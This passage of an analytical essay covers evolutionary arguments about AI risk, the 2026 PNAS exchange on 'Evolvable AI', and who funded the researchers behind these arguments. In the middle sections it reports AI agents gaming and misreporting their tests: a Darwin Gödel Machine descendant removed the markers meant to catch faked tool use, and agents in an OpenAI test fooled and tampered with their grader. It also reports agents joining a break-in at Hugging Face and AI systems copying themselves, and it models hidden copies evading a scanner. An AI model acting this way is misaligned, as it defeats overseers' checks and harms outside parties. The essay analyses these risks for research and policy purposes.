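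A human–AI pair needs more than dependence to be an individual. Selection can act on pairs only if the pairs themselves meet the Lewontin conditions, which requires them to leave descendant pairs. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already proposed that pairs might come to meet these conditions through ecological scaffolding, in which outside circumstances impose reproduction and inheritance on a group that has neither.

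Rainey illustrates scaffolding with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells, so every well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and used samples from each survivor to start two new wells. After 35 rounds the wells were still yellow, even though the green bacteria grew faster. When the researchers instead chose survivors at random, green took over completely. The researchers' procedure made the mixed communities reproduce, which the bacteria had no means of doing themselves.

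Rainey argues that a society could do the same to people by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and giving each child a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Families whose devices helped them raise more children would become more common, and so would those devices. Over time selection would favour devices and people that depended on each other, until the rule was no longer needed. Rainey thinks such transitions could happen soon and worries that someone might engineer one to do harm.

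Nothing like this inheritance exists yet. Millions of people share the same few models, so one person's AI barely differs from a neighbour's, and companies replace those models many times in a human generation. Rainey's later work gives more reason for caution. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes:

- AI systems that don't reproduce but shape the conditions in which people live and have children.
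- AI systems that do reproduce, and form partnerships with people as the two microbes did.
- AI systems that children inherit as a normal part of growing up.

Rainey says today's large language models broadly fit the first route, which changes how selection acts on people without creating a new individual. The other two routes could create one, but they require forms of reproduction that current systems lack. Even then, the result might not be a partnership. Transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, for example, began as an animal's own cells, then became separate lineages that spread from host to host at the hosts' expense.

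Hochberg says in the institute's statement that such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, since many earlier ones exchanged autonomy for more complex and stable forms of life. His point holds for the combined organism, but not necessarily for its parts. Mitochondria have been extremely successful if success means having many descendants, but they cannot live independently. Rainey and Hochberg describe much the same dependence that alarms Kulveit and colleagues, who judge it by how much control people keep.

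### Breeders and ecosystems

A second group of scientists was far more worried. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, with public research funding. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry developed the theory of major transitions with John Maynard Smith. *Evolvable AI* is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

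They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection happens in an open environment and human control weakens. Boudry and Friederich had drawn a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

The best-known example of the ecosystem kind is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve without anyone directing the programs, and parasites of those parasites follow. Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can emerge in very simple software, although its programs have always run inside a sealed simulation.

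The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Agents that score well are more likely to produce successors. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people still choose the tests, so the agents are domesticated, like maize in a breeding programme.

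Boudry is right about who sets the tests, but one of the machine's results shows that setting them can give little control. Researchers used special markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent had only pretended to use a tool. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the fault, so a breeder who relied on that score would have bred from that descendant.

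### Why cattle stayed tame

Müller and colleagues accept that a breeder scenario is less dangerous than an ecosystem, but doubt that breeders can keep control, because of the traits they select for. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that had no bearing on whether people could control their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to control. AI developers breed mainly for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control cattle. Under the Price equation, controllability will fall if the systems that score best also tend to be the hardest to control.

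Whether they do is an empirical question. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample, since decades of improvement have taken them far beyond any grandmaster without making them harder to manage. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent can run commands on the computers its supervisors use. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in 2026 involving about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Evolution didn't produce this behaviour, and nobody has shown that the agents wanted power.

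Müller and colleagues also argue that an organism doesn't need intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects. They therefore think evolvable AI could become a threat well before it matched human intelligence. A system that copied itself efficiently would eventually use resources that people need, whatever else it did.

They demand "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction. A simple calculation shows why they insist on complete control. Suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading without permission, and 100 of them have a quirk that hides them from a scanner. The scanner destroys 99.9% of the others, leaving about 1,000, so the hidden copies rise from 0.01% of the population to 9%. A second sweep leaves one ordinary copy and 100 hidden ones. The better the scanner is at removing ordinary copies,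 the faster the hidden ones become the majority.

The calculation applies to copies that are already reproducing unsupervised. A laboratory can also accidentally select for evasion, but it can change its tests or stop building successors. Absolute control over models that developers have already published would be very hard to achieve. It would also give great power to whoever exercised it, and Davidson considers an extreme concentration of power more likely than gradual disempowerment. Müller and colleagues also make more practical proposals, such as restricting replication and treating modified models as genetic material.

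### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and supported a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves, but he argued that the three scientists had exaggerated how close such evolution was. In response to their question of whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment", he pointed out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has no such history.

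In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

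Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that this principle ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. He accepted that a narrower rule against catastrophes might be reasonable. The Rio wording already leaves room for his objection, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires counting what people lose by it. The demand to plan for the worst outcome goes further than Rio did. It also does little to resolve the dispute. Both sides agree on banning self-copying agents, but they disagree about whether anything more is urgent, which depends on how likely the danger is.

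On that point the authors cited agreement among experts. Their own team included a founder of the theory of major transitions, and they called Hendrycks a top expert on AI safety. They found it alarming that he and the team had "converging 'intuition'" in favour of immediate regulation.

Agreement among experts is evidence to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to call for immediate regulation when the danger is near as when it is not. Two independent calls then multiply the odds that the danger is near by nine, but if the second expert simply adopted the first one's view, the two together multiply them by only three. Müller and colleagues were not independent of Hendrycks. In their reply, they say that their argument about how breeding can go wrong draws on his 2023 paper, which they also cite as the converging opinion.

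Three scientists who know a great deal about evolution and AI read Hendrycks's argument and found its biology sound. Their judgment is a useful check, because Hendrycks is neither a biologist nor a philosopher of biology. Boudry and Friederich also read the argument and weren't persuaded. Hendrycks's paper didn't measure how strongly selection acts on AI systems or how soon they might reproduce freely, so the three scientists' citation of it adds some support for his reasoning but almost none for the timing, which was the point in dispute.

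Elsewhere, the reply cites better evidence from two experiments, one in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction and another in which they broke into computers to do so. The reply acknowledges that evolution did not produce these abilities. Neither experiment shows that the copies would vary, pass on their differences, and survive long enough for selection to act, which an ecosystem scenario requires in addition to copying.

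The paper's point about testing is also strong. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry repeats that breeders tamed dogs without knowing any genetics. But a dog that bites affects the people near it, while a company may run one model everywhere at once. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, it has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a single failure. At ten million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

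Boudry is less convincing on deception. He argues that a deceptive language model has nothing at stake, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that they can depend on this, because an agent's scores largely decide whether it has successors. This doesn't require a desire to survive, and Boudry is right that such behaviour is far from a drive for dominance.

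### What to measure

Neither side had said how anyone would recognise the change from breeding to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS later that month, asked for a test that regulators could apply. They proposed assessing each AI system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
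- It can change them, for instance by rewriting or merging them.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as benchmarks, popularity or the ability to avoid deletion.
- It can act on the outside world through web browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

Three of these are close to the Lewontin conditions, and the others concern whether people still control the process. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep ancestry records showing which prompts, memories and merged models each version came from. These records would let researchers measure selection and, if a version turned out to be dangerous, help regulators find related versions.

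Despite the letter's title, its thresholds contain no numbers. Two ban agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision. The other four are requirements, such as independent logs of high-risk actions and shutdown tests planned in advance. Those rules are clear, but the five properties come in degrees, and many ordinary agents already have some of them. Epidemiologists measure the average number of new cases that each case causes. An equivalent for AI could help, counting the average number of further copies that each unsupervised copy makes before someone deletes it. The lineage dies out if that number stays below 1 and can grow if it rises above 1.

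### When selection might favour helping people

In November 2026, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a mathematical model that fits neither side's position. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people, even if helping slows their reproduction. Copies of one model share the same code and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. If people then restore mainly the copies that have helped them, helpfulness improves a system's chances of surviving such a failure.

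A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. In a normal period a self-directed copy, which spends everything on its own reproduction, leaves 2 successors and a helpful copy leaves 1.5. One period in ten brings a failure, after which people restore every helpful copy and no others. A lineage in which a fraction *f* of the copies is helpful multiplies by 2 − 0.5*f* in a normal period and by *f* in a failure. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

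0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 ln(*f*)

A lineage's average growth factor is greatest, at 1.55 a period, when *f*, the share of helpful copies, is 0.4. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest at first, then dies out at the first failure. One in which every copy is helpful survives, but its average growth factor is only 1.44. Selection therefore favours a lineage that is helpful 40% of the time, although no copy cares about people.

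The advantage shrinks and eventually disappears if self-directed copies can recover too. If each leaves an average of 0.1 successors after a failure, either because it repairs itself or because people restore it by mistake, the best share of helpful copies falls to 30%. At about 0.31 successors, it falls to zero. Lo and Zhao likewise find that selection favours no helpfulness once people choose too inaccurately or AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

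This bears on Hendrycks's kin selection argument that AI systems would have no evolutionary reason to help people because the two are unrelated. Lo and Zhao show that if people reward helpful systems directly, a condition like rb > c can hold, with relatedness replaced by how accurately people reward the systems that helped them. Boudry's breeders do the same thing, but in Lo and Zhao's model this could fail because checking AI systems takes effort and benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. People may therefore leave the work to others until too few are doing it.

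In the model, selection may favour less helpfulness than people need, such as AI systems that are helpful 40% of the time when people need 60%. Stronger penalties for unhelpful systems don't necessarily close the gap, because beyond some point systems gain more by looking helpful or avoiding inspection than by being helpful. But if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population causes the AI population to shrink too, and under the model's assumptions AI systems never drive people to extinction.

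Lo and Zhao don't estimate how often real systems fail or how accurately people reward them, so they identify conditions rather than forecast outcomes. Their basic case also assumes that helping people reduces an AI system's immediate growth. In today's market the reverse is often true, since companies run more copies of whatever customers find useful. The assumption fits better where a system benefits the customer but harms someone else.

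Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares the speeds of different kinds of evolution. In its simulation, the best behaviour suddenly changes, and only one individual in 10,000 has the new one. Under natural selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. It takes 22 if individuals can pass on what they learn, and about six if they can also generate and test new versions of themselves. These figures depend on the chosen settings, but they support the warning by Müller and colleagues that AI could evolve much faster than living things.

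Lo and Zhao then give the self-improving systems a faulty test. The more the systems search, the sooner they reach the wrong behaviour, while their scores keep rising. Natural selection eventually corrects the population because the few individuals with the right behaviour leave more descendants, but the correction can be extremely slow if the test is only slightly wrong. In this model, the right behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, so the correction would help people only where growth depended on serving them.

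## Who paid for the work and who did it

Delaney and colleagues doubted that AI companies would pay for much research on multi-agent safety. Philanthropists supplied most of the money on record, and they spread it very unevenly. CAIS received more than $20 million between 2022 and 2025, although it may not have kept all of it, and CAIF began with a $15 million pledge. The main known donor to ACS set aside about $300,000 for it in 2023 and 2024, the two years before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

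### General grants to CAIS

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 to CAIS in November 2022, four months before Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Much of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), CAIS received $1,433,000 in February 2023 for competition prizes, a workshop, and a fellowship that paid philosophers to study AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists a further grant, of $4,025,729, in April 2023.

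Another grant of $1,866,559 followed in October 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) called it an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, but the announcement gives no reason for the exit. The four grants came to about $12.5 million in twelve months. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, partly confirms this total. It shows that Good Ventures paid CAIS $9,185,729, the sum of the November and April grants. It also shows $333,333 from OpenAI's non-profit in 2024.

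Except for the fellowship money, these grants were for general support, so CAIS could spend them on research, staff or publicity without asking the donor first. A public campaign needs this kind of funding because it can't wait for someone to approve a research proposal before responding to the news.

CAIS had earlier taken money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the payments between May and September. FTX's new managers were investigating the exchange's payments before it failed and went to court after CAIS declined to account for the money voluntarily. CAIS may therefore have had to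 return some of it.

The other large donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose support grew as Open Philanthropy's ended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers money from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, lists $22,000 for CAIS. CAIS received $909,154 in the second half of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), and the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,146,000.

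Tallinn also gave to the CAIS Action Fund, a separate body that can lobby more freely than a US charity can. The $1,621,000 grant it received in 2024 and the grant to CAIS itself were the two largest on that year's list, and together made up about 15% of the round. The Action Fund seems to have depended heavily on Tallinn from the start. Cause IQ puts its total revenue for 2023 at $718,870, and Tallinn's grant in that year's second round was $600,000.

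### An endowment for CAIF

In May 2021, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, according to the foundation's early website. The donor has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the $15 million commitment as an endowment and says it looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years, or longer, that would be unlikely without its support. Without investment returns, the money would last 15 years at $1 million a year. Spending so far fits that timescale. The grant list the foundation published in December 2024 contains twelve research grants, most of them for more than one year. They total about $3.1 million, roughly a fifth of the commitment.

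One of the largest grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer establish a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies game theory for advanced AI agents. The Swiss donor promised the laboratory another $3 million directly, according to CAIF's *Announcements*. That is nearly as much as CAIF spent on all twelve grants. A smaller grant of £166,370 let Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. All three researchers later co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

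### Small grants to ACS

ACS had a much smaller team. Charles University lists five contributors to its research on natural and artificial intelligence, with Kulveit as coordinator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $243,500 for the group in the second half of 2023, nearly all of it through a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants, and only $64,000 for 2024. That is enough to pay a few researchers for a short time. The grants also understate the cost of *Gradual Disempowerment*, since four of its six authors gave no ACS affiliation and presumably had other employers.

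Tallinn's process for awarding grants helps explain why he funded ACS. Each evaluator in a round estimates how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. Software turns these estimates into recommended grants, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator and can adjust the result. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the system generally favours applicants whom at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those whom everyone moderately likes. This helps unusual research programmes such as ACS's, which a committee that averaged its members' opinions might never have funded.

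Grants to ACS grew after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $706,000 for ACS, eleven times the previous year's figure. All but $17,000 came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three evaluators. The panel's recommendation for ACS rose from $12,000 in 2024 to $689,000, while its total recommendations grew about fourfold, so its larger budget explains only a small part of the rise. The fund doesn't publish reasons for its recommendations, though the evaluators may have admired the paper.

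Tallinn pledged $306,000 of the $706,000 as matching money, which ACS would receive only as other people donated. If the match were one to one, for example, ACS would have to raise $306,000 from other donors to receive the full $306,000 from Tallinn.

### The grants on record

The amounts below come from donors' lists, court reports and tax filings. Those for Tallinn's fund are the amounts it recommended, except where an advance payment was larger. In 2025, for example, the fund recommended $289,000 for CAIS but had already paid it $433,911.

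| Recipient | Date | Donor | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | May–September 2022 | FTX | at least $6,500,000 | Bloomberg Law |
| CAIS | November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| CAIS | February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Good Ventures |
| CAIS | April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | Good Ventures |
| CAIS | October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | Open Philanthropy |
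| CAIS | First half of 2023 | Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute | $22,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAIS | Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | $909,154 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAIS | 2024 | Tallinn | $1,146,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAIS | 2024 | OpenAI's non-profit | $333,333 | Grantable |
| CAIS | 2025 | Tallinn | $433,911 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
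| CAIS Action Fund | Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | $600,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2024 | Tallinn | $1,621,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2025 | Tallinn | $772,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CAIF | 2021 | Center on Emerging Risk Research | $15,000,000 (commitment) | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| ACS | Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | $243,500 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
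| ACS | 2024 | Tallinn | $64,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ACS | 2025 | Tallinn | $706,000 ($306,000 of it matching) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

CAIS and ACS therefore shared a donor, while CAIF's founding money came from elsewhere. The amounts had little to do with how well each group argued. Open Philanthropy alone gave CAIS about forty times what Tallinn's fund recommended for ACS in 2023 and 2024, but ACS's argument about gradual disempowerment is at least as strong as Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI.

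### Public money for the biologists

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote *Evolvable AI* without help from any of these donors. They finished the paper at writing sessions at the Parmenides Foundation in Germany, where Szathmáry directs a research centre. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research credits support from the European Research Council, the European Innovation Council and Hungary's National Research, Development and Innovation Office. Researchers who rely on these ordinary sources of European science funding have no campaign staff to pay, and their jobs don't depend on continued interest in AI risk.

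The separation was more about money than ideas, since their paper draws on Hendrycks's argument about breeding. It also doesn't hold for every academic who worked on evolution or complex systems. Wolfram Barfuss, whose models showed when concern for the future makes cooperation worthwhile, received €172,000 from CAIF for research at the University of Bonn. The project is about when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to, and how the group's size and behaviour affect its members. This is close to the work Barfuss was already doing, so CAIF appears to have paid an established researcher to continue in a direction it liked.

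### The 44 authors

Barfuss also co-wrote CAIF's report, whose 44 authors are listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*. They include Kulveit and Gavenčiak of ACS, The Anh Han, who built the model of the AI race, and two other evolutionary game theorists, Paolo Bova and Theodor Cimpeanu. Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes work at Google DeepMind, Akbir Khan at Anthropic, and others at universities such as Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and Johns Hopkins. The report has a slight connection with CAIS, in that Hendrycks thanks its sixth author, Euan McLean, in the 2023 paper on natural selection.

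Hammond and colleagues state that authorship does not mean endorsement, so the list of 44 authors is not evidence that each of them, or their employers, accepts every claim. The authors probably didn't contribute equally. After Hammond, the names run alphabetically from Chan to Smith, then the alphabetical order restarts three times, at Barfuss, Bova and Conitzer, which suggests four groups with different roles.

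At least 14 of the authors, about a third, had a prior connection with the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which issued the report. Its website names ten of them as staff, trustees, advisers or affiliates, and its grant list to December 2024 includes seven, three of whom are also among the ten. Ten of the 14 are among the first 19 authors listed, and none is in the group that starts with Bova.

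Jesse Clifton, the third author, has the closest tie to the funding, as both a trustee of CAIF and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, which donated CAIF's endowment. Hughes advises CAIF, co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and was one of the two researchers behind the experiment on passing strategies between generations of agents, which CAIF's report cites. Allan Dafoe, the lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and a co-author of the 2019 essay on structural risk, is also a CAIF trustee.

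### A small circle or a small field

These ties support an unflattering account in which a few donors paid a few dozen people, who cited one another's work and signed one another's reports until the subject looked like a field with a consensus. Someone who came across Hughes's experiment, the founding paper on cooperative AI and the 2025 report might think three separate groups of researchers took the problem seriously, although Hughes worked on all three.

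The more charitable explanation for the overlap is that few people knew enough about both AI safety and interacting agents to write such a report, so a foundation looking for grantees and an editor looking for authors would contact the same people. If so, the overlap reflects how neglected the subject was, which fits what Delaney and colleagues found at the leading companies.

CAIF's list has 17 researchers, and seven of them are among the report's 44 authors. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the field. If CAIF had drawn both groups at random from a field of *N* people, the expected number on both lists would be 17 × 44/*N*, which is seven for a field of about 107 people but only 2.5 for a field of 300.

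A CAIF grant paid for a contest at a machine-learning conference in 2023, in which 117 teams trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The field, broadly defined, therefore had more than 107 people in it, although many of the contestants may have been students whom nobody would ask to write a report on catastrophic risk. Editors also don't choose authors at random. Any sensible editor would have wanted Conitzer and Michael Wellman, a grantee at the University of Michigan, because both were prominent in research on multi-agent systems long before CAIF existed.

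A scarcity of specialists seems to be the better explanation for who took part. Ten of the 17 grantees did not become authors, and 30 of the 44 authors have no tie to CAIF on its published lists. But scarcity doesn't make the participants' opinions independent. Specialists who share a funder, a set of examples and a co-author may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among specialists without those ties.

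Tallinn's grants provide a small test of favouritism. Deger Turan, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was an evaluator in 2024, shortly before the paper came out, and Turan's panel recommended nothing for ACS. ACS got $12,000 from another panel and $52,000 based on an average of all the evaluators' scores. In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh, an author of CAIF's report, served on a panel that recommended nothing for either ACS or CAIS. These cases count against the crudest form of favouritism, in which insiders vote money to their friends. A fuller test would compare the success rates of applicants with and without friends among the evaluators, but neither CAIF's list nor the fund's includes the applicants who got nothing.

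### What donors could have influenced

CAIF is the clearest case of a donor choosing the subject. The Swiss non-profit committed its money to cooperative AI almost four years before *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared, and Clifton, who works for its successor, helped to write the report. CAIF publishes both facts. It awards grants according to how important and neglected a subject is, and how readily more research would bring progress. These criteria give CAIF an obvious interest in finding that dangers between agents are important and neglected.

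The report does more than promote cooperation, since it lists collusion among the dangers. CAIF also acknowledges on its website that an agent better at understanding others may be better at deceiving them, and it says it prefers research that advances helpful skills faster than dangerous ones.

CAIS's donors gave it more freedom. Open Philanthropy described the organisation's work as research, field-building and advocacy to reduce existential risks from AI, and a paper on almost any serious danger would have fitted that description. Its money may have given Hendrycks time to write about natural selection, but there is no sign that anyone asked him to make that argument. OpenAI gave CAIS $333,333 in 2024, too late to affect the 2023 paper. The grant could in principle have made CAIS less critical of the company afterwards, but it was small compared with Tallinn's grants that year.

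ACS, by contrast, received its largest grant after the paper. Tallinn's evaluators may have rewarded an argument they already found convincing, which would help the group repeat and extend it. This is itself a form of selection, in which donors keep funding the researchers whose conclusions they like. Over several rounds, it could leave a field more unanimous than the evidence warrants, even if no researcher changes their mind.

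### Governments and laboratories begin to pay

Until 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) mostly ran its own funding calls. It accepted applications for research grants until January of that year and for doctoral fellowships until November. On 11 June 2026 it announced a much larger call in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call.

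The partners offered up to $10 million, more than three times the total of CAIF's research grants through 2024. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. The call closed in August, and the partners expected to name the winners in the autumn.

The funding is for research on agents that answer to different people and meet on shared digital infrastructure. Researchers could propose simulated marketplaces for testing these agents, study how networks of them fail, or look for ways to monitor large numbers of them at once. Another part of the money is for attacking the systems agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments, to find the weaknesses before someone else does. This work might address problems such as an agent breaking its promises under a series of pseudonyms, as the vending-machine agents could have done.

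CAIF expects market forces to solve some of these problems and others to be neglected. Delaney and colleagues had similar doubts, which the call only partly supports. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, did take part, but by supporting outside researchers alongside a government and a charity, and the partners haven't said how much each is contributing. Google DeepMind also had existing ties to CAIF, since two of the foundation's six trustees, Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work there.

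Selection is not among the call's four priority areas. A proposal to measure which agents users keep and copy might fit under the study of agent networks, but it would compete with work on sudden failures and unexpected collective abilities, which are topics named in the call.

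## How each group wrote for its audience

These groups had grants that gave them time to write, but they still had to persuade people who had never worried about competition among AI systems. CAIS wrote for the general public, CAIF for researchers and policymakers, and the Prague group for a machine-learning conference. Each group's audience affected how strongly it stated its claims, what evidence it used and what it left out.

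| | CAIS paper, March 2023 | *Time* article, May 2023 | CAIF report, February 2025 | ACS conference paper, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Anyone | Magazine readers | Researchers and policymakers | Machine-learning researchers |
| Form | Long essay with a technical appendix | Opinion article | Classification of risks | Position paper |
| Opening | Recent advances in AI, then two invented stories | A public statement on extinction, then an invented chief executive | AI agents that already trade assets and advise military commanders | A contrast with sudden AI takeover |
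| Main evidence | Animals and the history of AI | Social media algorithms and dishonest businesses | 13 case studies | Societies' dependence on human work |
| Main omission | How strongly selection acts on real AI systems | Cases where evolution produced cooperation | The benefits of many agents working together | A formal model of the whole process |

### A paper for everyone, with an appendix for specialists

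Hendrycks usually writes for researchers who run experiments on AI. In a footnote to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he says the paper is "for a wide audience" and that he simplified its style because the topic matters to everyone. He therefore starts the argument with two invented stories.

In Hendrycks's first story, a company called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level AI. Its researchers are all trustworthy, power does not corrupt them, and they sell the algorithm at such a reasonable price that nobody builds a rival. In the second, competing companies loosen the constraints on their agents until people lose control. Hendrycks introduces this story as "realistic" but soon calls it speculative and "far from certain". The pairing is persuasive because almost any competitive future seems more believable than OpenMind's. But it leaves out a middle case, in which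 several imperfect companies compete under regulators who catch some of their faults. Aviation developed in roughly this way, and Hendrycks discusses it later in the paper as a model for AI.

The simplified style also affects the order of the argument. After the second section, Hendrycks tells readers that the main argument is complete and that they can skip to the conclusion. The pages in between explain why reciprocity, kin selection and moral reasoning might not protect people from AI, and they contain most of his support for the premise that selection produces selfishness. Readers who skip them see that premise supported mainly by the examples of liver flukes, lions and cuckoos.

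An appendix addresses people who already know the field. It includes a table that contrasts Hendrycks's view with what he calls the view that "unreliable training causes misalignment". Six of its twelve rows come to this:

| Older view, as Hendrycks describes it | Hendrycks's evolutionary view |
|---|---|
| An advanced AI resembles an optimiser | Advanced AIs resemble living things |
| Only the AI in the top laboratory's server room matters | Many AI agents act in the world |
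| AIs will intend to disempower people | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intent |
| Aligning an AI to one person is enough | Collective behaviour and malicious agents matter too |
| Any misalignment leads to doom | Some misalignment is inevitable |
| Safety needs one airtight solution | Many social and technical measures can each reduce the risk |

The table let sceptical researchers worry about AI without accepting scenarios they had already rejected. One of these was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks argues that such an AI would do badly in a world full of AIs without that obsession. But he names nobody who holds all the beliefs in the table's left-hand column, so it is hard to tell how many of his colleagues he disagrees with.

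His claim that selection makes AI risk "a question of degree" also changes what a critic has to prove. He writes that someone who thinks selection will be weak must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different ones and that they won't face much competition. None of the three seems likely, but Boudry and Friederich's objection doesn't depend on any of them. A critic can accept that selection will be strong, as it was for dogs, and question only what it will favour.

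### From one sentence to a textbook

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures from more than two dozen countries signed it, according to the CAIS newsletter the following week. The statement gives no reason why AI might cause extinction, which helped people who disagreed about the cause to sign it together. The signatories included philosophers, economists, climate scientists and nuclear scientists.

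The next day, Hendrycks published *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023) in *Time*. He began with the "broad coalition of AI experts" behind the statement and acknowledged that people still debated the exact nature of the risks. He then asked readers to imagine a chief executive with an AI assistant that drafts emails at first, then takes over the inbox and the bank accounts, until the executive's role is largely nominal. The signatories had endorsed only a single sentence, but someone who read it alongside the article could easily think they had also endorsed Hendrycks's account of how things might go wrong.

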